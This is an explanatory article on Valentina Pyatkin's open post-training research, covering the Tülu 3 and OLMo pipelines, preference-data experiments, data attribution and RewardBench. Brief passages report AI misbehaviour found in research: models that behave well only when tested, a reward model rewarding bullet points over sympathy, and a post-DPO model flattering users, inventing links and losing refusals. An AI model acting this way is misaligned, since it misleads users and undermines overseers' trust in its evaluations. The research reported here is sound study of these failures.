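# Valentina Pyatkin on what open post-training research contributes to alignment

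## Who is Valentina Pyatkin, and what is open post-training?

Valentina Pyatkin is a computer scientist who works on the post-training of language models. A language model at first only predicts text. As Nathan Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far, and repeats that step to produce a whole passage. Post-training then turns it into a model that follows instructions and behaves as intended.

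Commercial developers publish little about how they do this. Open post-training means post-training whose data, code and recipe anyone can download, rerun and change. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, released its Tülu 3 models in November 2024 along with the data and code behind them. At the time, GeekWire called post-training a "critical but previously mysterious corner" of the AI world. Pyatkin was a core contributor to Tülu and also worked on OLMo, the language models that Ai2 trains from scratch and publishes in full.

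Pyatkin came to post-training from the study of meaning in text. After a bachelor's degree in Zurich and a master's in Edinburgh, she took her doctorate at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where Ido Dagan and Reut Tsarfaty supervised her. Much of her work from those years concerns what a text implies but doesn't state. In "She missed the train; she had overslept", readers infer that oversleeping was the cause, though no word marks it as one. *QADiscourse* (2020), which she wrote with three colleagues, expresses such links as questions and answers. A 2022 award for Israeli women, recorded in Schmidt Sciences' *Valentina Pyatkin*, supported her postdoctoral research at Ai2 and the University of Washington, where Yejin Choi advised her. Her homepage still lists "underspecified, ambiguous and implicit language" among her interests, and she has continued to pursue this interest in her work on post-training.

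Her current position is less clear. On her homepage, where the newest item dates from March 2025, she describes herself as a postdoctoral researcher looking for a faculty job. *From Instructions to Interaction*, an undated talk announcement from Stony Brook University, also lists a part-time affiliation with the ETH AI Center in Zurich. She mentors students there and works on post-training for the Swiss AI Initiative, which develops the multilingual Apertus models. In spring 2026, her account on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, showed a new Swiss AI dataset of prompts, apparently for training models to follow instructions. None of these records mentions a faculty appointment.

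### One prompt through three stages

The pipeline Pyatkin describes on her homepage consists of supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each stage adjusts the same parameters, the numbers that determine the model's predictions, but needs a different kind of data. Suppose a user writes, "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. Use exactly three sentences and avoid the word 'light'."

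A model trained only to predict text may not answer the prompt. It may well continue with "Explain to a ten-year-old why grass is green", because the prompt looks like the start of a list of exercises, and such lists are common on the web.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers to prompts. A person, or a stronger model, supplies an answer such as: "Sunshine is a mix of many colors. Air bounces the blue part around far more than the red part. That is why blue reaches your eyes from every side of the sky." Training then raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of that answer, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. Over many thousands of such pairs, the model learns to answer prompts in the tone and layout of the examples. But imitation is an imprecise way to teach a rule such as a three-sentence limit. If the model tends to add a fourth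 sentence, the mistake shows up at only one token, the marker that ends the answer, among several dozen that the model may already predict well.

Preference data consists of prompts with two or more answers and a record of which answer a person or a model judged better. For example, the answer above could be paired with one that explains Rayleigh scattering and wavelengths, also in three sentences and without the forbidden word. Both are correct, but a judge who has a child in mind will choose the plainer one. The dataset records that choice, usually without the reason.

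Developers can use that record in two ways. The older way is to train a reward model, a model that gives an answer a score, which further training then tries to raise. The standard design rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far any single update can move the model. Developers usually add a penalty for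 drifting away from the starting model, because reward models are unreliable on text unlike their training data. A reward model can also be useful without further training. In best-of-N sampling, a developer generates N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method in Pyatkin's pipeline, trains on preference data directly, without a separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the model from the SFT stage and derives a score from the comparison with it:

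score of an answer = β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the frozen copy)

These scores go into the Bradley–Terry formula, and training widens the gap between the better answer's score and the worse one's. The constant β controls how strongly the method keeps the new model close to the old one. DPO takes less compute than PPO because the model does not have to write new answers during training. But because only the gap counts, the probability of both answers can fall, as long as the worse one's falls faster.

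The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. For the sky prompt, a few lines of code can split the answer into sentences, count them, and search for "light". An answer that passes both checks gets a reward of one, and any other gets zero. For a mathematics problem, the program would compare the final number with the known solution. Nobody has to write an example answer, because the language model produces many attempts and an algorithm such as PPO makes the successful ones more likely.

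The program can also give full marks to a false answer. An answer built around the claim that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea will pass if it has three sentences and doesn't use the word "light". Whether the answer is true and suitable for a child still depends on what the earlier stages taught the model. The prompt combines a request that a machine can check exactly with one that two sensible people could judge differently, and this distinction matters for the rest of Pyatkin's work.

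### What an open release contains

Most models that people call "open" reveal little of this process. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but its training data and recipe may be secret. A fully open model comes with its parameters, training data, code, recipe and evaluation tools. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) makes much the same distinction, and adds checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to the list of what a fully open model includes.

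| Part of the release | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the finished model | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Often secret | Yes |
| Training code and recipe | Often secret or incomplete | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Rarely | Yes |
| Evaluation tools | Varies | Yes |

Few model families are fully open. In a lecture slide, Imanol Schlag (2026) listed three: Ai2's Olmo, the Swiss Apertus, and K2 from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. He classed far better-known models as open-weight, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Schlag co-leads Apertus, so he has a stake in which models count as fully open, but his classification agrees with the definitions above.

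Tülu 3 falls between the two categories. Ai2 published all of its post-training, including the fine-tuning data, which Ai2 describes on the project's website as the part of the process that developers most often keep hidden. But the main Tülu 3 models start from Llama 3.1, whose original training data Meta has not released. Outside researchers can therefore trace what the three post-training stages did to the model, but not what it had learned before them. With OLMo they can trace both, because Ai2 also publishes the earlier training data.

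Even with this limit, open post-training gives researchers much more than a plain open-weight release does. With only a finished model's parameters, a researcher can confirm that the model stops after three sentences when asked to. To find out whether the example answers, the preference data or the checking program produced that behavior, the researcher also needs the data and, ideally, a copy of the model from before each stage.

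### What she means by alignment

Pyatkin has published no definition of alignment. She comes closest in the Stony Brook abstract, where she writes that usable language models require post-training methods that "align models to human values", cope with underspecified inputs, and generalize to diverse instructions. On a strict reading, alignment is only one of these three requirements, and she has most to say about the other two. A broader notion of alignment, as getting a model to do what people want, would include all three.

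An underspecified input leaves out something the answer depends on. The sky prompt, for example, gives the child's age but not what the child already knows. In the announcement of a talk at UC Irvine, *Training Precise Language Models for Imprecise Humans*, Pyatkin (2025) places preference modeling at the underspecified end of a spectrum and instructions with verifiable constraints at the fully specified end. "Explain to a ten-year-old" belongs near the underspecified end, and "exactly three sentences" at the fully specified end. The talk's abstract is about precision and the ambiguity of the language people use to make requests, and it does not use the word "alignment".

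Pyatkin proposes that a model lacking important context should ask for it. At Stony Brook, she argued that "more consequential outputs demand more context". In an earlier paper, *ClarifyDelphi* (2023), she and six colleagues trained a model to ask questions about everyday moral situations. If told that someone took a friend's car, the model might ask whether the friend had agreed, or what color the car was. The researchers rewarded questions whose possible answers would lead to very different moral judgments, so asking about permission earns a high reward and asking about the color earns almost none. The method does not determine which judgment is right.

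Models can also struggle to generalize to new instructions. A model trained on counting sentences may fail when a user wants every sentence to begin with a different letter. Pyatkin reports that most models "severely overfit" to a small set of such constraints, and she recommends RLVR to address this.

Pyatkin discusses human values only briefly in her abstracts, and more fully in two co-written papers listed on her homepage. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues including Pyatkin, starts from the observation that several values can bear on one situation and can conflict, as honesty and kindness do when a friend asks for an opinion. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), which she wrote with Paul Röttger, Valentin Hofmann and others, is about measuring the values that models express. The team found that models answered a political questionnaire differently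 when they could reply freely instead of picking an option, and that small changes of wording also shifted the answers. If a questionnaire cannot establish what values a model expresses, researchers cannot use it to show that post-training has brought those values closer to anyone's.

The abstract for *Toward Verifiably Steerable Language Models*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes post-training differently, as shaping how models "align with human intent". It repeats whole sentences from the Stony Brook abstract and is very probably Pyatkin's as well. Intent and values can conflict, since a user may clearly intend something harmful. A checking program tests only whether the model carried out the stated request, not whether it should have, which is a question about values. Neither abstract explains how to resolve a conflict between intent and values.

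This work differs from alignment research on models that deceive people or resist control. In the cases Pyatkin studies, the model fails because it lacks context or was trained on too few kinds of instruction, and better data or a well-chosen question can help. Researchers on deception consider a model that has the relevant information but still works toward something else, perhaps behaving well only when it detects a test. Better data is a less certain remedy for such a model, because good test results no longer show how it will act elsewhere. Pyatkin has made no known public statement about models that deceive people or resist control.

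Her public record is small. The talk abstracts, each about a paragraph long, are the longest statements of her views in her own voice. She posts on the social network Bluesky and has given one podcast interview, which Women in AI Research (WiAIR)'s *All Episodes* lists as "Open Science and LLMs" and dates to September 17, 2025. The hosts' short promotional posts for the interview need careful handling. In one, WiAIR reported asking her whether open models can outperform closed ones such as Claude 3.5, but left her answer for the recording. The rest of her record is joint work. Her Hugging Face page lists 29 papers, and the one on Tülu 3 has 23 authors, seven of whom, including Pyatkin, share equal credit. That paper's conclusions are the group's, and the author list doesn't show which of them she would put in the same words herself.

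## What can researchers learn from open data and recipes that closed models do not show?

Pyatkin has personally said little about why openness matters. In posts about Tülu 3 in November 2024, she singled out its larger set of preference data, RLVR, and an evaluation toolkit that includes tests the developers set aside while building the model. Other teams can use all of these, but listing them does not explain why openness matters.

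Pyatkin spoke at greater length in a September 2025 podcast interview, which Women in AI Research summarizes as a conversation about the future of open science, language-model research and extending what models can do. The hosts' slogan for the episode was "Can open science beat closed AI?", which isn't evidence of her own view. Two weeks later, Women in AI Research posted her remark "Inclusivity is about saying: Come sit with us!", which is about who feels welcome in the field, not whether developers should publish their data.

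The scientific case for openness therefore has to come mostly from the research itself, and it rests on controlled experiments. When every stage is public, a researcher can change one part, rerun the rest as before, and attribute any difference in the result to that change. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model. They learn little even from comparing two versions, because the developer may have changed the data, the algorithm and the safety rules at once.

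### What Ai2 released

Tülu 3 comes in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The team collected prompts from public datasets and generated more for particular skills. It then removed prompts that overlapped with its benchmark questions, since a model that has trained on a test question can get it right without having the skill it tests. Supervised fine-tuning produced a first model, which Ai2 published separately.

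The preference stage for the 8-billion-parameter model used 271,000 prompts. Several models answered them, including much larger ones and the fine-tuned Tülu model itself. The model's own answers matter because DPO shifts the probabilities of particular texts, and shifting them for texts the model would never write may change little in practice. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, scored the answers, and the team paired the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPT-4o's judgments at about $10,000. The final stage, RLVR, trained the model on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program can check.

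The team used one set of tests to make its choices and kept another for the end. Developers who try dozens of data mixtures and keep the one that scores best are partly fitting the model to the test. The second set shows how much of the gain carries over to tests that didn't guide those choices.

Such broad testing is necessary because improving one skill can weaken another. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, a senior colleague of Pyatkin's on the project, told Tech Brew (2024) that a model trained to code or answer hard science questions may lose the ability to answer "Who is Barack Obama?" or write a poem. Anyone who changes the Tülu 3 mixture can rerun the same tests to check for such losses.

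Ai2 then applied the recipe to its OLMo models. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the OLMo 2 release included the full training data, the training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints, with post-training that followed Tülu 3. *Olmo 3* (2025), which accompanied the models Ai2 released that November, extends this openness to the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency that goes into a model. The main addition for post-training was Dolci, a collection with step-by-step reasoning examples for SFT, contrasting answers for preference training, and harder prompts for reinforcement learning. Outside researchers could now study how a reasoning model's behavior develops, starting from the raw text.

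### Changing one part at a time

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran experiments of this kind in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, five months before Tülu 3 appeared. Pyatkin was the fifth of nine authors. The study is now dated because it started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that Ai2 had fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2. The team varied four parts of preference training in turn and scored the results on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Before any preference training, the model averaged 56.8.

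| Part changed | Held fixed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data (14 datasets) | Starting model, DPO | From 51.5 with the worst dataset to 61.0 with the best |
| Algorithm (DPO to PPO) | Starting model, best dataset | 61.0 to 62.2 |
| Reward model (13 to 70 billion parameters) | PPO, best dataset | 62.2 to 62.8 |
| Prompts for PPO | PPO, reward model | Little or no change overall |

Data mattered far more than anything else, but larger datasets were not reliably better. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, did about as well as HH-RLHF, with 158,530. In the best datasets, judges rated each answer separately for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness instead of giving one overall judgment.

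The most important result for alignment involves Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Training with DPO on the site's 2024 votes raised the instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.7 but cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The authors infer that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. A developer who watched only the instruction-following score would have counted this as progress. With a closed model, outsiders might notice the loss of safety but could not trace it to the votes.

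The case for PPO is weaker. On the same data, it beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points across five datasets, improving coding, safety and reasoning but losing 2.5 points in truthfulness. But the team had cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs for this comparison. For the Stack Exchange data, that cut alone lowered the DPO model's average by 1.1 points, from 57.8 to 56.7, which is more than the average gap between the algorithms. Tülu 3 still used DPO for its preference stage.

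Larger reward models helped in a similarly narrow way. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 53% to 58%, but the overall average barely changed, even though the larger reward model had scored much better on RewardBench, which tests reward models directly.

### Cheaper preference data

If careful judgments matter more than the quality of the answers being judged, the answers might not need to be very good. Geng and colleagues tested an extreme version of this idea on Tülu 3. Pyatkin was not an author, but Ivison was, and some of the team work at Ai2, so their test is not a fully independent check on Ai2's recipe.

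The team kept the SFT model and the prompts and replaced only the preference data. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters generated every preferred answer, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version generated every rejected one. The team assumed that the larger model's answer was better without having anyone judge the answers, and GPT-4o's later judgments matched that assumption in 80.5% of cases. Generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

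The SFT model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks before preference training. Training on Tülu 3's preference data raised the average to 63.0, and training on the weak pairs raised it to 63.4. The 3-billion-parameter model that generated the preferred answers in those pairs averaged only 57.5. On OLMo 2 7B, the weak pairs again performed about as well as the original data, averaging 55.0 against 54.8. These averages exclude safety, which the team tested separately.

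A small experiment shows how a model can improve by training on answers no better than its own. The team took a Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. When both answers in a pair had three headings, DPO changed almost nothing. In DPO, the model learns the direction of the difference between the two answers and can move well past both. That helps when the difference is quality, but it can also exaggerate any quirk that happens to separate preferred answers from rejected ones.

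The authors also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. Let a stand for how closely a model's parameters point in the correct direction, with 1 for perfect agreement. A student learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher to those of a worse one, and can improve if

(a of better teacher − a of worse teacher) × (1 − a of student²) > a of student × overlap

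The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's own error. With very many parameters, unrelated errors are almost always close to perpendicular, so the overlap is near zero and even a small gap between two bad teachers is enough. Training must also stop before the student starts to learn the teachers' mistakes. Real language models are far more complicated, and the two Qwen models may well share errors with the student, so the proof makes the result plausible but doesn't fully explain it.

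Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, performance rose with the quality gap between the two models and then leveled off, but pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made Tülu worse. The authors suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of answers that were all better than Tülu's own. The method lets a university group build competitive preference data without paying for a commercial judge. Nobody could have established this without Tülu 3's prompts and its checkpoint from before the preference stage.

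### Tracing a behavior to its examples

Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal computations, used Ai2's data to find the source of an unwanted behavior. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared OLMo 2 7B just before and just after DPO. Both versions refused harmful requests, such as writing a message that spreads false information about a competitor. When such a request came with a formatting rule like "no more than 50 words", the earlier version still refused, but the later one often complied. These requests have the same structure as the sky prompt, and the later version seems to have followed the checkable limit instead of using judgment.

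To find the cause, the researchers recorded activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They took 150 prompts on which the two versions disagreed, subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the compliant answer, and averaged the differences to get a direction in the model's internal space that represented this failure. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they then subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched that direction. In the top-ranked pairs, one answer refused a harmful or explicit request, the other complied, and the dataset recorded the compliant one as better.

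A ranking like this only suggests which pairs cause harmful answers, so they retrained the model to check. Removing the top 30,000 pairs cut harmful answers on 120 test prompts by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs cut them by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and dropping those from the four worst contributors cut harmful answers by 84%. Once they knew the direction, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time.

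In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) went on to predict such effects before training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. The team measured which features were more common in preferred than in rejected answers across Dolci's roughly 260,000 pairs, then ran DPO and checked what had changed. Predictions about the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation in the changes (R² = 0.9), and predictions about particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the figures don't measure how well the method works on unfamiliar prompts.

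Refusals weakened here too, in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models also refused harmless requests less often, so part of the effect is a general readiness to answer, which most users would welcome. Nobody would have thought to test for some of the other changes. After DPO, a Llama model flattered users who asked pseudo-profound physics questions, and it supplied more web links on sensitive subjects, almost all of them invented. It also became better at naming the benchmark a question came from. This matters for the removal of test questions described above, because a dataset can reveal a good deal about a test without containing its questions.

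Repairs worked unevenly. The most consistent method for refusals changes the reward directly:

new reward = old reward − λ × score for the unwanted concept

The constant λ sets the strength of the correction, and a negative value encourages a concept instead. For the narrower behaviors, the best repair helped on average, but the improvement was statistically reliable only for the invented links. In one case, the team filtered out the preference pairs behind a type of objectionable fan fiction, but DPO still made the model more likely to write it. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data for the earlier SFT stage, so releasing only the preference data would have left the result unexplained.

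Goodfire is building the technique into a commercial product, which it advertises in *Predictive Data Debugging*, and Ai2 presented the work in September 2026 as proof of what its openness makes possible. Both organizations therefore have a stake in the results, which makes outside checks more important. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B strengthened during SFT and weakened during DPO. They, too, could predict the DPO changes from the dataset alone, with a rank correlation of 0.741.

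Rosser and Lee report less encouraging evidence in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on 25,000 SFT examples, scored each example for its contribution to various unwanted behaviors, removed the worst, and retrained. They tried several scoring methods, including variants of Goodfire's. Except for refusal, this filtering worked little better than removing examples at random. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* suggests one explanation, that filters miss mild traces of a trait, which are enough to pass the trait on to the model.

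The conflict may be smaller than it looks. A preference pair isolates a difference between two answers to the same prompt, while an SFT example combines tone, layout, content and attitude, any of which it may share with thousands of other examples. Refusal, where tracing worked in both settings, is also unusually easy to recognize. Researchers can reasonably expect to trace sharp, visible behaviors in preference data, but have much less reason to expect this for diffuse traits. A diffuse trait may remain even after a developer removes the obvious examples of it.

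### Larger models and misuse

In all of these experiments, the researchers trained models with at most 70 billion parameters, and most were far smaller. The findings may not hold for the largest commercial systems, which have gone through much more post-training on data that outsiders have not seen. The best evidence that they do is that the loss of refusals appeared in both Llama and Olmo models and did not fade with size. In the OLMo 2 family, it was stronger at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. But that trend covers a limited range of sizes and provides little evidence about a system whose developers have trained specifically against this failure.

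A different reply is that open models don't need to resemble the largest ones closely. Nathan Lambert, Pyatkin's colleague on Tülu 3, told Turing Post that he doesn't believe open models will ever catch up, but that they will drive the next ten years of AI research. The Goodfire researchers call fully open systems "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice in which biologists work out mechanisms before looking for them in people. One of them, Leon Bergen, told Ai2 that "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. The analogy is fair as long as someone then looks for the same mechanisms in the largest models. Methods should transfer better than numerical results. A commercial laboratory can rank its own preference pairs with some computing time, whether or not its refusals fell by the same amount as Olmo's. But only the laboratory can run that check,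 and outsiders will learn the result only if it chooses to publish. Pyatkin is not known to have answered the objection publicly.

The other worry is misuse. Hajishirzi told Tech Brew that users can pick the parts of the Tülu data that suit their goals. She gave the example of a company that wants a model for science questions and cares less about safety because only its own staff will use it. Someone with worse intentions can do the same. Goodfire's method carries a similar risk, because a list of the examples that weaken refusals also helps anyone who wants to add more of them. Developers can't recall a dataset once others have copied it.

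Ai2 defends openness by its benefits, arguing that researchers need data, code and checkpoints to assess claims about safety, and that trust should not rest on a developer's assurances. The Goodfire studies support this, since outsiders found a safety flaw in data that Ai2 had published, apparently without noticing the problem. But these benefits don't settle how much harm openness might do. A stronger defense is that misusers can already download capable open-weight models and fine-tune away the refusals with a modest number of examples, so the data and recipe for a less capable model give them little extra. This argument weakens as open models improve. In Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, the discussion of risks accordingly centers on the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, though it also covers how open weights and code help safety research.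 Pyatkin has made no known public statement on misuse either.

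## Why does she stress the quality of reward model evaluation?

Goodfire's researchers found the weakened refusals in OLMo 2 only after DPO had finished. With RLHF, developers can look for some faults earlier by testing the reward model before its mistakes affect a language model.

Pyatkin has said little on her own about evaluating reward models. In the Stony Brook abstract, she lists "critical AI evaluation" in her research agenda and criticizes standard reward models for "often making decisive choices even when human annotators are split". The general argument comes from a March 2024 post she wrote with LJ Miranda, Jacob Morrison and Nathan Lambert to announce Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark for reward models. They argued that reward models learn people's preferences and RLHF passes those preferences on to language models, yet few researchers had tested reward models systematically.

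In the accompanying paper, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) present evaluation as a way to learn which values a reward model contains. Developers documented their language models at length but gave far less attention to the reward models used to train them. New preference datasets often had no test set. On the older test sets, reward models could not score much above 60 to 70% accuracy because the people who had judged the answers disagreed.

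Any such test has to compare answers, because a reward model's score means nothing by itself. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so scores of 3.5 and 1.5 mean the same as 103.5 and 101.5.

Training penalizes the model by −log P for each recorded choice, where P is the probability the formula gives to that choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. A model can lower this penalty by scoring answers on quality, or on anything else that tends to accompany the chosen answers, such as length.

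### The first RewardBench

RewardBench has 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores each answer separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher. To avoid the disagreement that limited earlier test sets, the team looked for pairs in which one answer was better for a reason anyone could check, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other answer. The items cover ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning.

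The best of more than 80 models, the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM, got 96.9% of the ordinary chat items right but only 76.8% of the harder ones. Some well-regarded models did worse than chance on the trick questions. Starling-RM-34B was right on 91.9% of the hard pairs from one public chat test, but on only 31.3% of pairs whose rejected answer responded to a similar but different prompt. RLHF with such a reward model could train a language model to give fluent answers to a different question from the one asked.

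The safety items come closest to showing a reward model's values. UltraRM-13B correctly favored a helpful reply to 94.8% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, but it favored a refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite tendency, favoring a helpful reply to 41.6% of the harmless prompts and a refusal for 93% of the dangerous requests. A developer who picked either one without testing it would have passed its bias on to the finished model.

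Reward models soon scored too high on this test for it to distinguish them well. In a comparison in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, two models with 8 billion parameters averaged 93.1 and 93.6. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) also found, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF.

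### One good answer against three bad ones

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* to be harder and to predict such results better. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from real, previously unreleased chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share. The first version had borrowed many prompts from public tests of language models. When a reward model benchmark shares prompts with the tests it should predict, their scores may correlate highly because of the overlap rather than because they measure the same skill.

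| Domain | Items | What makes an answer good |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no false statements |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the correct result |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as the request warrants |
| Focus | 495 | It addresses the actual prompt, not a slightly altered one |
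| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers |

The rules in the second domain follow IFBench, an instruction-following test on which Pyatkin is first author. In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model must score the good one highest. A model that assigned scores at random would be right 25% of the time, compared with 50% if there were only two answers.

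Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first version. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 93.1 to 73.1. Part of this drop comes from the format, which requires a model to rank the good answer above three bad ones instead of one. A model that beats a single bad answer 93% of the time would beat all three only 80% of the time (0.93³) if the comparisons were independent. They all involve the same good answer, so they are not independent, and the true loss should be smaller. When Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned the items back into pairs for *R-Align*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.1, compared with 79.5 in the four-answer version. The two teams averaged their results differently, but the gap suggests that the format accounts for much of the added difficulty.

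Precise instructions were the hardest domain for most of the leading models. The overall leader, a newer Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1 but got only 66.3% of these items right, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 41.9%. Such a reward model might well give a high score to a graceful explanation of the blue sky that used the forbidden word "light". For rules like this, it is safer to have a program check the answer and set the reward.

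The Ties domain tests the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. If the prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, red and green are both right and brown is wrong. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. Scores of 5 for red, 2 for green and 1 for brown are in an acceptable order, but the gap between red and green is larger than the gap between green and brown. RLHF with those scores would push a model to answer "red" nearly every time.

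The experiments for *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used the benchmark without this domain because model judges had to name the single best of four answers, which makes no sense when several are equally good. The position paper *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) calls for more evaluation that takes calibration into account, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

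### Does a high score lead to a better model?

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on their benchmark with their performance in two uses. For best-of-N sampling, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the performance of its selections was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

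The link between benchmark scores and PPO results was much weaker. The team trained the same Tülu model with 17 different reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and the DPO version of Tülu 3 averaged 60.3. Suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the model's average to roughly the DPO level. Ivison and colleagues had likewise found that a much more accurate reward model barely changed the overall average.

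Some of the highest-scoring reward models, however, hardly improved the Tülu model. They were built on Meta's Llama Instruct models, whereas the model being trained was Tülu's own SFT version. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, but the difference in their post-training was enough to limit the improvement. Performance also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

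Best-of-N sampling is less sensitive to reward model errors because it only selects among answers that the model would write anyway. PPO keeps moving the model toward whatever scores well, so the model can end up writing text that the reward model overrates. A reward model that shares the trained model's origin may be more reliable on the text that model writes, though the experiment doesn't establish this. The experiment used 17 reward models and one starting model, so it also can't show how general the effect is.

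Anyone choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling can therefore largely rely on the ranking. For PPO, the ranking helps identify models that may perform poorly, but a high score does little to guarantee good results. Malik and colleagues advise developers to "take the recipe" of a top model and train their own version within their own setup, instead of downloading the finished one. Developers can do this only if the model's makers have published the data and settings, so the advice is also an argument for open post-training. However, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, used a Skywork reward model as released and added a penalty for long answers.

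*R-Align* reports a more serious failure. Lai and colleagues compared two reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On pairs from RewardBench 2, Qwen3-14B was right 87.9% of the time and RRM-32B 88.5%. They then trained the smaller Qwen3-8B with each reward model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the trained model's performance on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

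A reward model can choose the better reply for a bad reason. On RewardBench 2, the reasons RRM-32B wrote for its correct verdicts did not match a reference explanation in 36.7% of cases, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. The team gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The reward model rightly chooses the sympathetic reply, but it does so because that reply has bullet points. A model trained with this reward model could then earn the reward by using bullet points without showing any sympathy.

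The result may also be partly due to Qwen3-14B belonging to the same family as the model it trained. Another experiment addresses this objection better. The team trained some reward models from the same Qwen3 models on verdicts alone and others on verdicts and reasons, and the second group produced better language models. But Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, so the measure may favor models that reason like Gemini.

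*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) extends this kind of testing to long research reports. Having experts judge these reports is too expensive to do at scale, and it was still unclear how reliably reward models could judge them.

### When the vote is split

In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Lambert said that the first RewardBench "didn't fully capture the complexity of real-world human preferences". Its successor covers more skills, but most of its items still have one clearly right answer, and the team was cautious with safety prompts about which users might disagree. A top ranking therefore doesn't necessarily show how a reward model handles questions that divide people.

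Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), with Pyatkin as last author, studied those questions in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual votes behind two datasets whose public versions had contained only combined results. Annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five did. These figures leave out cases in which people had only slight preferences.

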